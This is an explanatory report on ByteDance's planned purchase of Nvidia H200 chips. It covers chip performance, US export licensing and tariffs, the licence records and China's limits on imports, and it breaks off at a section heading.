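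The combined total makes ByteDance look smaller than it was, because it was competing with the four companies separately. According to analysts cited by Simonetta, data centres cost less in China than in the United States, so a Chinese company can build the same computing capacity for less money. This advantage applies more to buildings and power than to chips, which were the largest item in the December budget. American companies could also buy Nvidia's newest chips for their home data centres, while ByteDance was waiting for permission to import an older one.

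ByteDance was well ahead of other Chinese companies in capital spending. Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, less than ByteDance's Nvidia plan alone, and Alibaba's was 126 billion in the year to March 2026. In May, ByteDance was discussing spending at least 400 billion yuan, nearly twice as much as the two of them together.

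## Which Nvidia chips did ByteDance want, and how many would the money buy?

The H200 is the only Nvidia chip named in the December reports. At the prices reported around that time, 100 billion yuan would have bought about 530,000 to 715,000 H200s if ByteDance had spent all the money on them.

ByteDance would probably have preferred a newer chip than the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. By late 2025 Nvidia was selling Hopper's successor, Blackwell, but the US government barred it from China. Nvidia had planned a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, the B30A, and Chinese companies were willing to pay about double the H20's price of $10,000 to $12,000 for it, according to Reuters figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*. With Blackwell barred, the H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that ByteDance could hope to import.

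### How the H200 compares with other Nvidia chips

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's table of eight-chip boards lists the same computing speed for both chips, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, while the H100 has 80. The H200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s), about 40% higher than the H100's.

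The table lists every chip's computing speed without "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if engineers have set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia's page for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which assumes sparsity. The speed without it is 1,979 trillion, according to Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's servers.

The H20 column uses Nvidia's specifications as given in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The figures for the B200, a Blackwell chip, come from Nvidia's page for an eight-chip server, divided by eight. The table includes Rubin, which Nvidia was selling in late 2026, for comparison.

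| | H20 | H200 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| Speed of links to other chips | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 | 140,000 |

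The H20 has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth but only 15% of its computing speed. Removing cores can't explain the whole gap in speed. A benchmark result suggested that the H20 had 41% fewer cores than the H100, but its 8-bit arithmetic is 85% slower, so Nvidia must have reduced the speed of the remaining cores too.

### Total processing performance

The last row of the table is the measure that US export rules use. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

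TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on the same scale. The formula includes the 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Chipmakers already count them that way in their datasheets, so one can just multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result is used.

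The H200 scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8) and the H20 scores 2,368 (296 × 8). Their 16-bit speeds, 990 and 148 trillion, give the same totals apart from rounding. The rules exclude sparsity, so the H200's advertised speed of 3,958, which would have doubled its score to 31,664, doesn't count.

The H20's score shows how closely Nvidia designed it around the rules of October 2023. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China whatever its size. Below that, the rules also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials used density to restrict weaker data-centre chips, which a company could buy in greater numbers to train a large model, without also restricting old chips and gaming hardware. The controls start at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a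 density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, fell just outside both ranges.

TPP does not measure memory performance. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's, but it can read its memory only 1.2 times as fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a limit on memory bandwidth for the chips it made eligible for China. The H200 is below its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6.5 TB/s, and the B200 is above both.

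### Why memory limits the speed of a chatbot

If ByteDance ran a model with 70 billion weights and stored each weight in one byte, the model would take up 70 GB. To produce one token for one user, the chip would have to read all 70 GB from memory. At 4.8 TB/s, an H200 would need 14.6 milliseconds, limiting it to about 69 tokens per second. An H20 would need 17.5 milliseconds, limiting it to about 57 tokens per second.

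The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 140 billion operations. At full speed, an H200 finishes them in 0.07 milliseconds and an H20 in 0.47. Both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so the H200's much faster arithmetic makes almost no difference to a single user.

A busy service avoids much of this waste by answering many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of every conversation in the group, or batch. Reading the weights takes the same time whatever the batch size, but the arithmetic grows with each conversation. On an H20, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading once the batch reaches about 37 conversations, and adding more then slows everyone down. An H200 reaches that point at about 206. In this example, an H20 could produce at most about 2,100 tokens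 per second across all its users, compared with 14,100 for an H200.

Real chips fall well short of these ceilings, partly because each conversation also takes up memory. The chip stores intermediate results for the text so far, known as the KV cache, and has to read them along with the model's weights. Once the 70 GB of weights are loaded, an H200 has 71 GB left for the cache and an H20 has 26 GB, so the H200 can handle bigger batches or longer conversations. According to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H200's extra memory matters most for long conversations.

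Nvidia's tests suggest that memory size matters as well as bandwidth. An H200 running Meta's Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, produced 1.9 times as much text as an H100. The two chips have the same computing speed, and the difference in bandwidth explains only a factor of 1.4. Nvidia also ran the H200 with batches of 32 requests and the H100 with batches of eight, and larger batches make better use of each reading of the weights. The figures are preliminary, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, chose the model and settings.

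### What ByteDance could do better with H200s

ByteDance could run Doubao on H20s fairly well. For small batches of short conversations, the H20 was a better buy than the H200 because it provided more memory bandwidth per dollar. At $11,000, the middle of the reported range, an H20 cost $2.75 for each gigabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with $4.17 for an H200 at $20,000, the price the Financial Times's sources gave for the trial order.

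The H200 was better value for large batches and for long inputs. Before a chatbot answers, it processes everything the user has sent. It can work on all those tokens at once, so computing speed usually limits this step. With the same 70-billion-weight model, an H200 would take at least 0.7 seconds to process a 10,000-token document, and an H20 would take at least 4.7 seconds. Users would notice the difference, especially if they uploaded long files or used AI agents, which reread a lot of text as they work.

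The gap matters even more in training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The 20,000 H200s in ByteDance's trial order, using 16-bit numbers and running at 40% of their maximum speed, could finish in about 18 days. The same number of H20s would need about 117 days.

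ByteDance would need about 134,000 H20s to make up the difference. They would cost roughly $1.5 billion instead of $400 million and draw up to 54 megawatts instead of 14. Engineers would also have to coordinate nearly seven times as many chips. The slower H20 has links as fast as the H200's, so each chip would spend less of its time waiting for the others, which might narrow the gap a little.

The case for buying H200s was therefore strongest if ByteDance wanted to train large models in mainland China. Tom's Hardware similarly suggested that the company needed Nvidia's chips for training and might run finished models on chips of its own design. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese alternative, still lagged behind the H200 in training large models, according to The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. But ByteDance was already training models on Nvidia chips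 abroad, and its traffic in China was growing fast, so it could well have used many of the H200s to run Doubao.

### How many H200s 100 billion yuan would buy

At 6.9961 yuan to the dollar, 100 billion yuan was $14.29 billion, which would buy about 715,000 H200s at $20,000 each.

Other reports gave higher prices. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported on 31 December that Nvidia was expected to charge about $27,000 per chip. Wccftech reported that Chinese media put the price of eight H200s at around $200,000, or $25,000 each. The table shows how many chips 100 billion yuan would buy at each price, with the computing speed and electricity use of the chips alone. One exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, here with 8-bit numbers.

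| Source of the price | Price per H200 | Number of chips | Computing speed | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xing | $20,000 | 715,000 | 1,414 exaflops | 500 megawatts |
| Wccftech | $25,000 | 572,000 | 1,131 exaflops | 400 megawatts |
| SiliconANGLE | $27,000 | 529,000 | 1,048 exaflops | 371 megawatts |

The reported prices may not cover the same goods. Wccftech described the $200,000 as the price of an eight-chip "cluster" and said that a comparable set of H20s cost about as much. Eight H20s at $10,000 to $12,000 each would cost less than half of that, so the price may have included the server as well as the chips. In that case, each H200 would have cost much less than $25,000. The Financial Times's $20,000 may have been a favourable price for a large customer, or an earlier price.

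Buyers without an official supply faced higher prices. Tom's Hardware reported that resellers valued smuggled eight-chip H200 servers at 50% above the official Chinese list price. If a $27,000 chip carried the same markup, 100 billion yuan would have bought about 353,000 chips.

The table's figures are upper limits, even at official prices. ByteDance would also have needed servers and network equipment, and Nvidia might have passed on any US government levy on the sales. If the 100 billion yuan had to cover servers and networking, and these added 50 cents to each dollar spent on chips, it would have bought about 476,000 H200s at $20,000 each, or 353,000 at $27,000. If the 100 billion was for chips alone, ByteDance could have paid for the other equipment from the remaining 60 billion yuan of its budget.

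ByteDance may have meant to spend some of the 100 billion yuan on other Nvidia chips. If it planned to spend only the 15 billion yuan increase over 2025 on H200s, it could have bought about 107,000 at $20,000 each or 79,000 at $27,000 each, still several times the trial order.

### The computing power and electricity involved

Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips and reaches 700 exaflops with 8-bit numbers. The 715,000 H200s would have had about twice the computing speed of that site, and 529,000 would have had 1.5 times its speed. Nvidia is also working with the company Noetra on a national AI data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, or about 481 exaflops. ByteDance's purchase would have had two to three times the computing speed of that centre.

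The H200s would have needed several times as much electricity as Rubin chips with the same total computing speed. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, not counting the rest of the server. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, of which the chips account for only 8, at the 1,000 watts each listed in NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*. If H200 servers have proportionally similar overhead, 715,000 chips would need about 890 megawatts, or nearly a gigawatt with cooling. The smaller purchase, at $27,000 a chip, would need about 660 megawatts before cooling.

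The 715,000 H200s would have compared better on memory, with more than four times the bandwidth of Nvidia's 100-megawatt site and over eight times the capacity. Older chips bought in large numbers can therefore be quite useful for running chatbots, which depends on memory, even if they are an expensive way to do arithmetic. But Rubin can work with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 doesn't support. For models that work well at that precision, a single 100-megawatt Rubin site reaches 1,400 exaflops in training, about the same as all 715,000 H200s at 8 bits.

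The fleet would also have been large compared with Doubao's traffic. In June 2026 Doubao handled 180 trillion tokens a day. Spread over 715,000 H200s, that is about 2,900 tokens per second for each chip, a fifth of the ceiling in the 70-billion-weight example. This is a rough guide, because Doubao's models may be larger or smaller than 70 billion weights, traffic has peaks, and chips in a real service don't reach the ceiling. But it suggests that a purchase of this size would have left room for training or for several more years' growth in some products.

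### Why it could not have been a single order

ByteDance's trial order was for 20,000 H200s, worth $0.4 billion. A company testing a supplier with an order that size has no reason to commit to 715,000 chips at the same time, and the price still varied by a third between reports.

Nvidia also did not have enough stock to fill such an order along with those from other Chinese companies. It had about 700,000 H200s, according to The Daily Star, while Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million. ByteDance's 100 billion yuan would have bought between three-quarters and all of that stock, leaving little or nothing for Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturer, TSMC, to increase production, but new chips take months to make.

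The 2 million orders show that Chinese companies wanted far more than trial quantities. They can't all have been firm commitments, though, since the Chinese government had not yet approved any imports. In January 2026 Nvidia began asking Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full upfront. On those terms, a firm order for the whole amount would have required ByteDance to pay $14.29 billion for chips that might never be allowed into China. ByteDance could reduce that risk by ordering in batches, as it obtained permission and had servers and electricity ready.

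## What did US export rules allow ByteDance to buy?

By 11 May 2026, the US government had licensed Nvidia to export 75,000 H200s to ByteDance. At $20,000 each, they were worth $1.5 billion, about a tenth of ByteDance's planned spending on Nvidia chips. A separate licence allowed AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, to sell ByteDance 75,000 chips. Before December 2025, BIS would almost certainly have refused both licences.

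### Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025

President Trump announced the change on his social network, Truth Social. According to DW, he wrote that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, on conditions that protected national security. He said that he had told President Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded positively. The Commerce Department was still working out the details, and AMD, Intel and other American companies were to get the same treatment.

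Trump also wrote that "$25% [sic] will be paid to the United States of America", but did not say who would pay it. Reuters asked the White House what he meant and got no immediate answer. Reuters's longer report, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), called it a fee on the sales, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* described it as a cut of the revenue, but in January it turned out to be a tariff.

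The post did not change the export rules, so BIS still applied a "presumption of denial" to H200s for China, meaning it would refuse an application unless the seller gave it a strong reason not to. Nvidia applied to supply ByteDance on 9 December, the day after the post, according to the licence records that accompany the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). When the South China Morning Post described ByteDance's plan on 31 December, Nvidia had the president's promise and a pending application, but BIS had not yet issued the rule that would make approval likely.

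### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. For the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Officials could still reject an application or approve fewer chips than the seller requested. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

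The easier review applied only to chips shipped from the United States for users in China or Macau, a limit the law firm Covington stressed in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The presumption of denial remained if Nvidia shipped the same chips to China from Taiwan, or if a company in China passed on H200s it already held. It also remained for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so ByteDance could not use the new route to buy H200s for its data centres abroad. BIS separately restricted renting chips abroad in November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

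The H200 had about three-quarters of the maximum TPP and memory bandwidth that the rule allowed. To qualify, a chip also had to be already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

### The limits on volume

Nvidia's exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count ran from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application. BIS's introduction to the rule states the limit in number of chips and the regulation states it in total TPP, but for a single model the result is the same.

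All Chinese buyers shared this cap. ByteDance could have bought at most 715,000 H200s with 100 billion yuan. To sell it that many, Nvidia would have needed American sales of at least 1.43 million, even if it sold none to anybody else in China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which would have required American sales of over 4 million. Nvidia does not publish unit sales for each model, so it is hard to tell how close it came to the cap. The rule also removed the reason to design a weaker chip just for China, as Nvidia had done with the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have had a cap of zero.

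Nvidia also had to certify that the exports would not harm its American customers. It could not fill a Chinese order if that would delay an existing or future American order for any of its advanced chips. Production for China also could not take up factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

These conditions were much easier to meet for finished chips than for new ones. Selling the H200s that Nvidia already had in stock required no factory capacity. To sell more, Nvidia would have needed TSMC to make them, and would have had to show that no American customer was waiting for chips from the same production lines. ByteDance's full Nvidia plan could have used up the stock by itself, so the supply conditions alone made it doubtful that ByteDance and its competitors could all get what they wanted.

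### What ByteDance had to accept

Some of the conditions applied to the buyer, and Nvidia had to vouch in its application that they were met. ByteDance could not use the chips for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also could not give military users or companies on the Entity List remote access to the chips. It had to describe how it screened its customers and physically protected the data centre. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the ban on military use would be very difficult to enforce, Nextgov reported.

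The conditions on remote use were the most awkward for ByteDance, because its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, rents out computing power. Nvidia had to give BIS a list of all customers who would rent the chips remotely and were based, or had a parent company, in China or seven other places. For Volcano Engine, this could have meant listing most of the customers it intended to serve with H200s. The rule includes AI training and inference in these rental services, so businesses that paid to use the Doubao models on these chips may also have counted.

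A cloud provider also had to agree not to share the weights of any model trained on the chips with users not named in the licence, unless BIS gave permission. Read literally, this would have barred ByteDance from publishing the weights of a model trained on its H200s. Using the chips for Douyin and the Doubao chatbot would have been far simpler, since their users are not renting computing power.

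The last condition was that an independent laboratory had to confirm, before each shipment left the United States, that the chips were no more powerful than stated in the licence application. The laboratory checked their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and the speed of their links to other chips, and could test a sample from each batch. It had to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time, which would suspend the easier review for all exporters using it until they found another.

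Nvidia had applied to export chips to ByteDance five weeks before any of these conditions existed. The application could still proceed because the rule let applicants promise to supply the certificates later, before the chips were exported.

### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

On 14 January, the day after BIS issued the rule, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on a very small group of AI chips. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines the group by two sets of technical ranges. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The other was evidently written for AMD's MI325X, since Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section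 232 authority* (2026) names both chips. The ranges are narrow enough to exclude the H100, which has slower memory.

A tariff is a tax on imports, so it is an odd way to charge for exports. But an export tax or licence fee would have raised the same legal doubts as the government's earlier 15% share of H20 sales. Under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president can tax imports that threaten national security. The H200s had to enter the United States before the government could use that power.

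Chips made in Taiwan can go straight to China, so there was no commercial reason to send them through the United States. The January rule created one by easing the review only for exports from the United States and requiring the laboratory test to take place there. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that Nvidia had to import foreign-made chips and pay the duty before it could export them under a licence. An H200 for ByteDance would therefore go from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia would pay the tariff and the laboratory would test the batch, and then to China.

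The proclamation presents the tariff as a response to American dependence on foreign chipmakers, not as a charge for selling to China. But it exempts chips for use in large American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, which leaves chips for use outside the United States as the main target. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* reaches the same conclusion. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that American customs normally gives importers who re-export goods. Drawback would have cancelled most of the charge.

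The BIS rule also required the laboratory to carry out its tests in the "customs territory" of the United States. This meant Nvidia could not avoid the tariff by using a laboratory in a US foreign trade zone. Companies can bring goods into these zones without paying duty, but the zones legally count as outside the customs territory.

If customs officers valued an H200 at $20,000, the tariff came to $5,000 per chip, or $375 million for the 75,000 in ByteDance's licence. The amount could have been lower, because the value at import may be less than the price the final customer pays. It could have been higher if Nvidia imported complete servers, because the tariff applies to any product in the listed customs categories that contains such a chip.

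The tariff may also explain some of the differences between reported H200 prices. A $20,000 chip plus the whole duty would cost $25,000, the price Wccftech gave. If the government instead took a quarter of the final price, Nvidia would have to charge about $26,700 to keep $20,000, which is close to SiliconANGLE's $27,000. This is only a guess, because the prices may have covered different goods.

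### How long approval took

The first approvals came more than two months after Trump's post. In late February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House hearing that the department had not yet approved any H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. By 16 March, two senior Democrats had read the first licence and objected to it, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported.

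ByteDance's approval must have come between Peters's testimony and 11 May, when BIS summarised the licences it had granted. The wait from Trump's announcement was therefore between 11 weeks and five months. Nvidia has said that the review and licensing process lasted "more than half a year". That is longer than the time between the announcement and the summary, so the company was presumably also counting later steps or applications.

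BIS may have moved faster than its staff wanted. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed employees to speed up the approvals. A BIS spokesperson later said that decisions involved consultation among several government agencies. Both accounts could be true, since agencies can consult each other under pressure.

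### The licence records

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications by July 2026, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the applications. He used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest.

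Companies applied to export 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them (about 26%) in 21 licences, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Some of the remaining 74% may still have been pending rather than refused.

ByteDance appears in the records under two names. Nvidia has a licence to sell 75,000 chips to Beijing ByteDance Technology, and AMD has one to sell 75,000 to Beijing Zitiao, a ByteDance unit. The table compares these with the approvals for four other companies listed in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

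| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 457,868 | 52% |

ByteDance and Tencent received the same total, twice as much as Alibaba. The committee noted that the four companies in the table other than ByteDance were all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

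BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". This was their status in May, and deliveries to ByteDance began only in the summer.

### How many chips did Nvidia request for ByteDance?

News reports on the records do not give the number of H200s that Nvidia asked to sell ByteDance, but the figures for Tencent allow a rough estimate. J News Network reported that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000, and BIS approved 75,000, or 17%. If BIS cut ByteDance's request by the same proportion, Nvidia had also asked for about 445,000. If it approved the average share of 26%, the request was for roughly 294,000. Both estimates are well below the 530,000 to 715,000 H200s that ByteDance's full planned spending on Nvidia chips could have bought.

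But BIS probably did not use percentages, because the figure of 75,000 recurs too often. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, 75,000 AMD chips for ByteDance, and a total of 75,000 chips for Alibaba. A standard ceiling for each large buyer from each supplier would explain the pattern, and would fit Nvidia's statement that the approvals came with "limited volumes". In that case, the licence shows only that ByteDance probably wanted at least 75,000 chips.

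The rule sets no limit for individual buyers. If officials applied one, they did so through their discretion in individual cases, and a company planning its budget in December 2025 could not have found it in any regulation.

### What the licensed chips were worth

The table below compares the value of ByteDance's 75,000 H200s with the full 100 billion yuan, using the prices and exchange rate reported in December 2025. The last column uses the narrower reading of the plan, in which ByteDance would have spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips anyway and only the extra 15 billion depended on the H200.

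| Price per H200 | Value of 75,000 | In yuan | Share of 100 billion yuan | Share of 15 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.50 billion | 10.5 billion | 10% | 70% |
| $25,000 | $1.88 billion | 13.1 billion | 13% | 87% |
| $27,000 | $2.03 billion | 14.2 billion | 14% | 94% |

If ByteDance meant to spend the whole sum on H200s, the US government allowed it to buy only a small part of what it wanted. On the narrower reading, the licence covered most of the extra purchase, so the US limit would have mattered much less. The AMD chips were not part of the Nvidia plan, and would have added another $1.5 billion if they cost as much as H200s.

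The licence covered 75,000 chips, nearly four times the trial order of 20,000 H200s. They could finish the 18-day training run from the earlier example in under five days, if engineers could make them work together as efficiently as the chips in that example.

### Was the allowance 75,000 or 100,000?

Press reports in August 2026, before the committee published the records, gave a higher figure. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each. At $20,000 a chip, ByteDance's full allowance would cost $2 billion, or 14% of its planned Nvidia spending.

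The 75,000 figure is better supported, because it comes from BIS's records, which list the buyer, the supplier and the date of the application. James described the 100,000 only as what the allowance was "understood to be". The two figures are compatible, since 75,000 is within "up to 100,000", and a source may have rounded up. BIS could also have approved more chips for ByteDance after 11 May. It was still granting licences in July, including to a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other Chinese firms, but no report from that time mentions a second Nvidia licence for ByteDance.

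## Why did so few of the chips reach ByteDance in China?

Few chips arrived mainly because the Chinese government let companies import very few H200s. By May 2026 the US had licensed 75,000 for ByteDance, but only about 10,000 had reached the company in mainland China by August. At $20,000 to $27,000 each, those 10,000 chips were worth 1.4 to 1.9 billion yuan, or 1.4% to 1.9% of the 100 billion yuan plan.

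### How the Chinese government held up imports

Trump said Xi Jinping had responded positively to his December 2025 offer of H200s, but the Chinese government approved no imports that month. It is hard to tell how much the lack of Chinese approval mattered at first, because the US Commerce Department did not ease its licensing rule until mid-January and was slow to approve sales after that.

Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that by May the department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, but none had received any chips. From then on, the obstacle was Chinese import approval. Feng (2026) wrote in *Game-changer?* that the Chinese government had deliberately restricted purchases of the H200 as part of its drive for technological self-sufficiency.

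The delay occurred despite strong demand. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. The asking price was about four and a half times the $200,000 that Chinese media had reported for eight H200s in late 2025. Small numbers of chips were also entering the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

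### What the government may have wanted

The best-supported explanation is that officials wanted to keep a market for Chinese chipmakers. A company like Huawei needs sales to pay for its next designs, and customers willing to adapt their software to its chips. If ByteDance had filled its data centres with H200s, its engineers could have kept writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Huawei would have lost both the revenue and the engineers' work on adapting software to its chips.

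The government's later terms for allowing some imports fit this motive well. Companies had to explain why they needed an Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one, and officials wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. Demand for inference grows with every new user, so this would have left Chinese chipmakers the larger and steadier part of the market. Companies would have imported the H200 mainly for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind.

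Security may also have played a part, though reports on the 2026 import decisions don't mention it. They mention dependence on American technology and the growth of Chinese chipmakers. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and the H200 had to pass through an American laboratory before export, which would not have eased any existing suspicions of tampering. But officials who thought the chips were dangerous would have been unlikely to let the country's largest internet companies install thousands of them.

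The case for bargaining is mostly circumstantial. Trump's offer followed trade negotiations with China, so Chinese officials could have held back their approval to get better chips or other concessions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to its Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with China. This shows that the American side was linking export controls to the wider relationship, but not that Chinese officials were trading H200 imports for anything in particular.

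### The limited opening in July

On 8 July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. A separate source told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy some.

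Analysts told Feng that the change was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of chips for training while Chinese manufacturers improved their own. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. On this reading, officials had kept the policy's direction but concluded that a complete block was hurting Chinese AI companies more than it was helping Chinese chipmakers.

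Even 200,000 chips would have been about a third of the 579,868 Nvidia chips that the US had licensed for all Chinese buyers by May. If Chinese officials had divided the 200,000 in the same proportions as the American licences, ByteDance would have received about 26,000.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun, but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". His remarks covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

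### The 10,000 chips that arrived

The Financial Times published the first account of substantial deliveries on 18 August. Two people told the newspaper that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that a few other Chinese companies might soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James described the Chinese permits as import licences that officials granted case by case.

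In early November, a source told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. Officials were probably handing out a standard allotment, since companies of different sizes were unlikely to ask for the same number independently. The source did not name ByteDance, but the account suggests that it had not received a second batch by then.

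ByteDance's 10,000 chips were half the trial order it was considering in December 2025, and 13% of the number in its US licence. They could still train the model with 100 billion weights from the earlier example in about 35 days, compared with 18 days for the full trial order.

The H200s could have handled little of Doubao's traffic. Running a model with 70 billion weights, for example, an H200 could produce at most 14,100 tokens per second, so 10,000 of them could produce about 12 trillion a day. Doubao's models were handling 180 trillion a day by June. The government wanted companies to use the H200s for training anyway.

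### Why ByteDance could keep the other chips only in Hong Kong

According to the Financial Times's sources, the Chinese government wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong was convenient because it is a separate customs territory from mainland China, while US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. A company could therefore send chips there under a US licence for China without needing Chinese import approval. ByteDance could not use the same licence for a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

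ByteDance's engineers on the mainland could in principle use chips in Hong Kong over a network, so an H200 there can replace a Chinese chip about as well as one in Beijing can. That makes the rule an odd way to protect Huawei, and it is better explained by a worry about American hardware inside mainland networks. Officials may also have known that Hong Kong could not run many of the chips.

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* stressed that Hong Kong lacks the electricity for the chips. If ByteDance had bought all 75,000 of its licensed chips and kept 65,000 in Hong Kong, those 65,000 alone would have drawn up to 46 megawatts, or about 80 megawatts with the rest of the server hardware, before cooling. That is a very large data centre for a city with little spare land, and ByteDance would have been competing for sites and power with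 Tencent, Alibaba and every other company in the same position.

Chips that a company can't use are a poor investment because they lose value as newer ones appear. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations old. It is not known how many chips ByteDance chose to buy on these terms.

### The chips stored in Hong Kong

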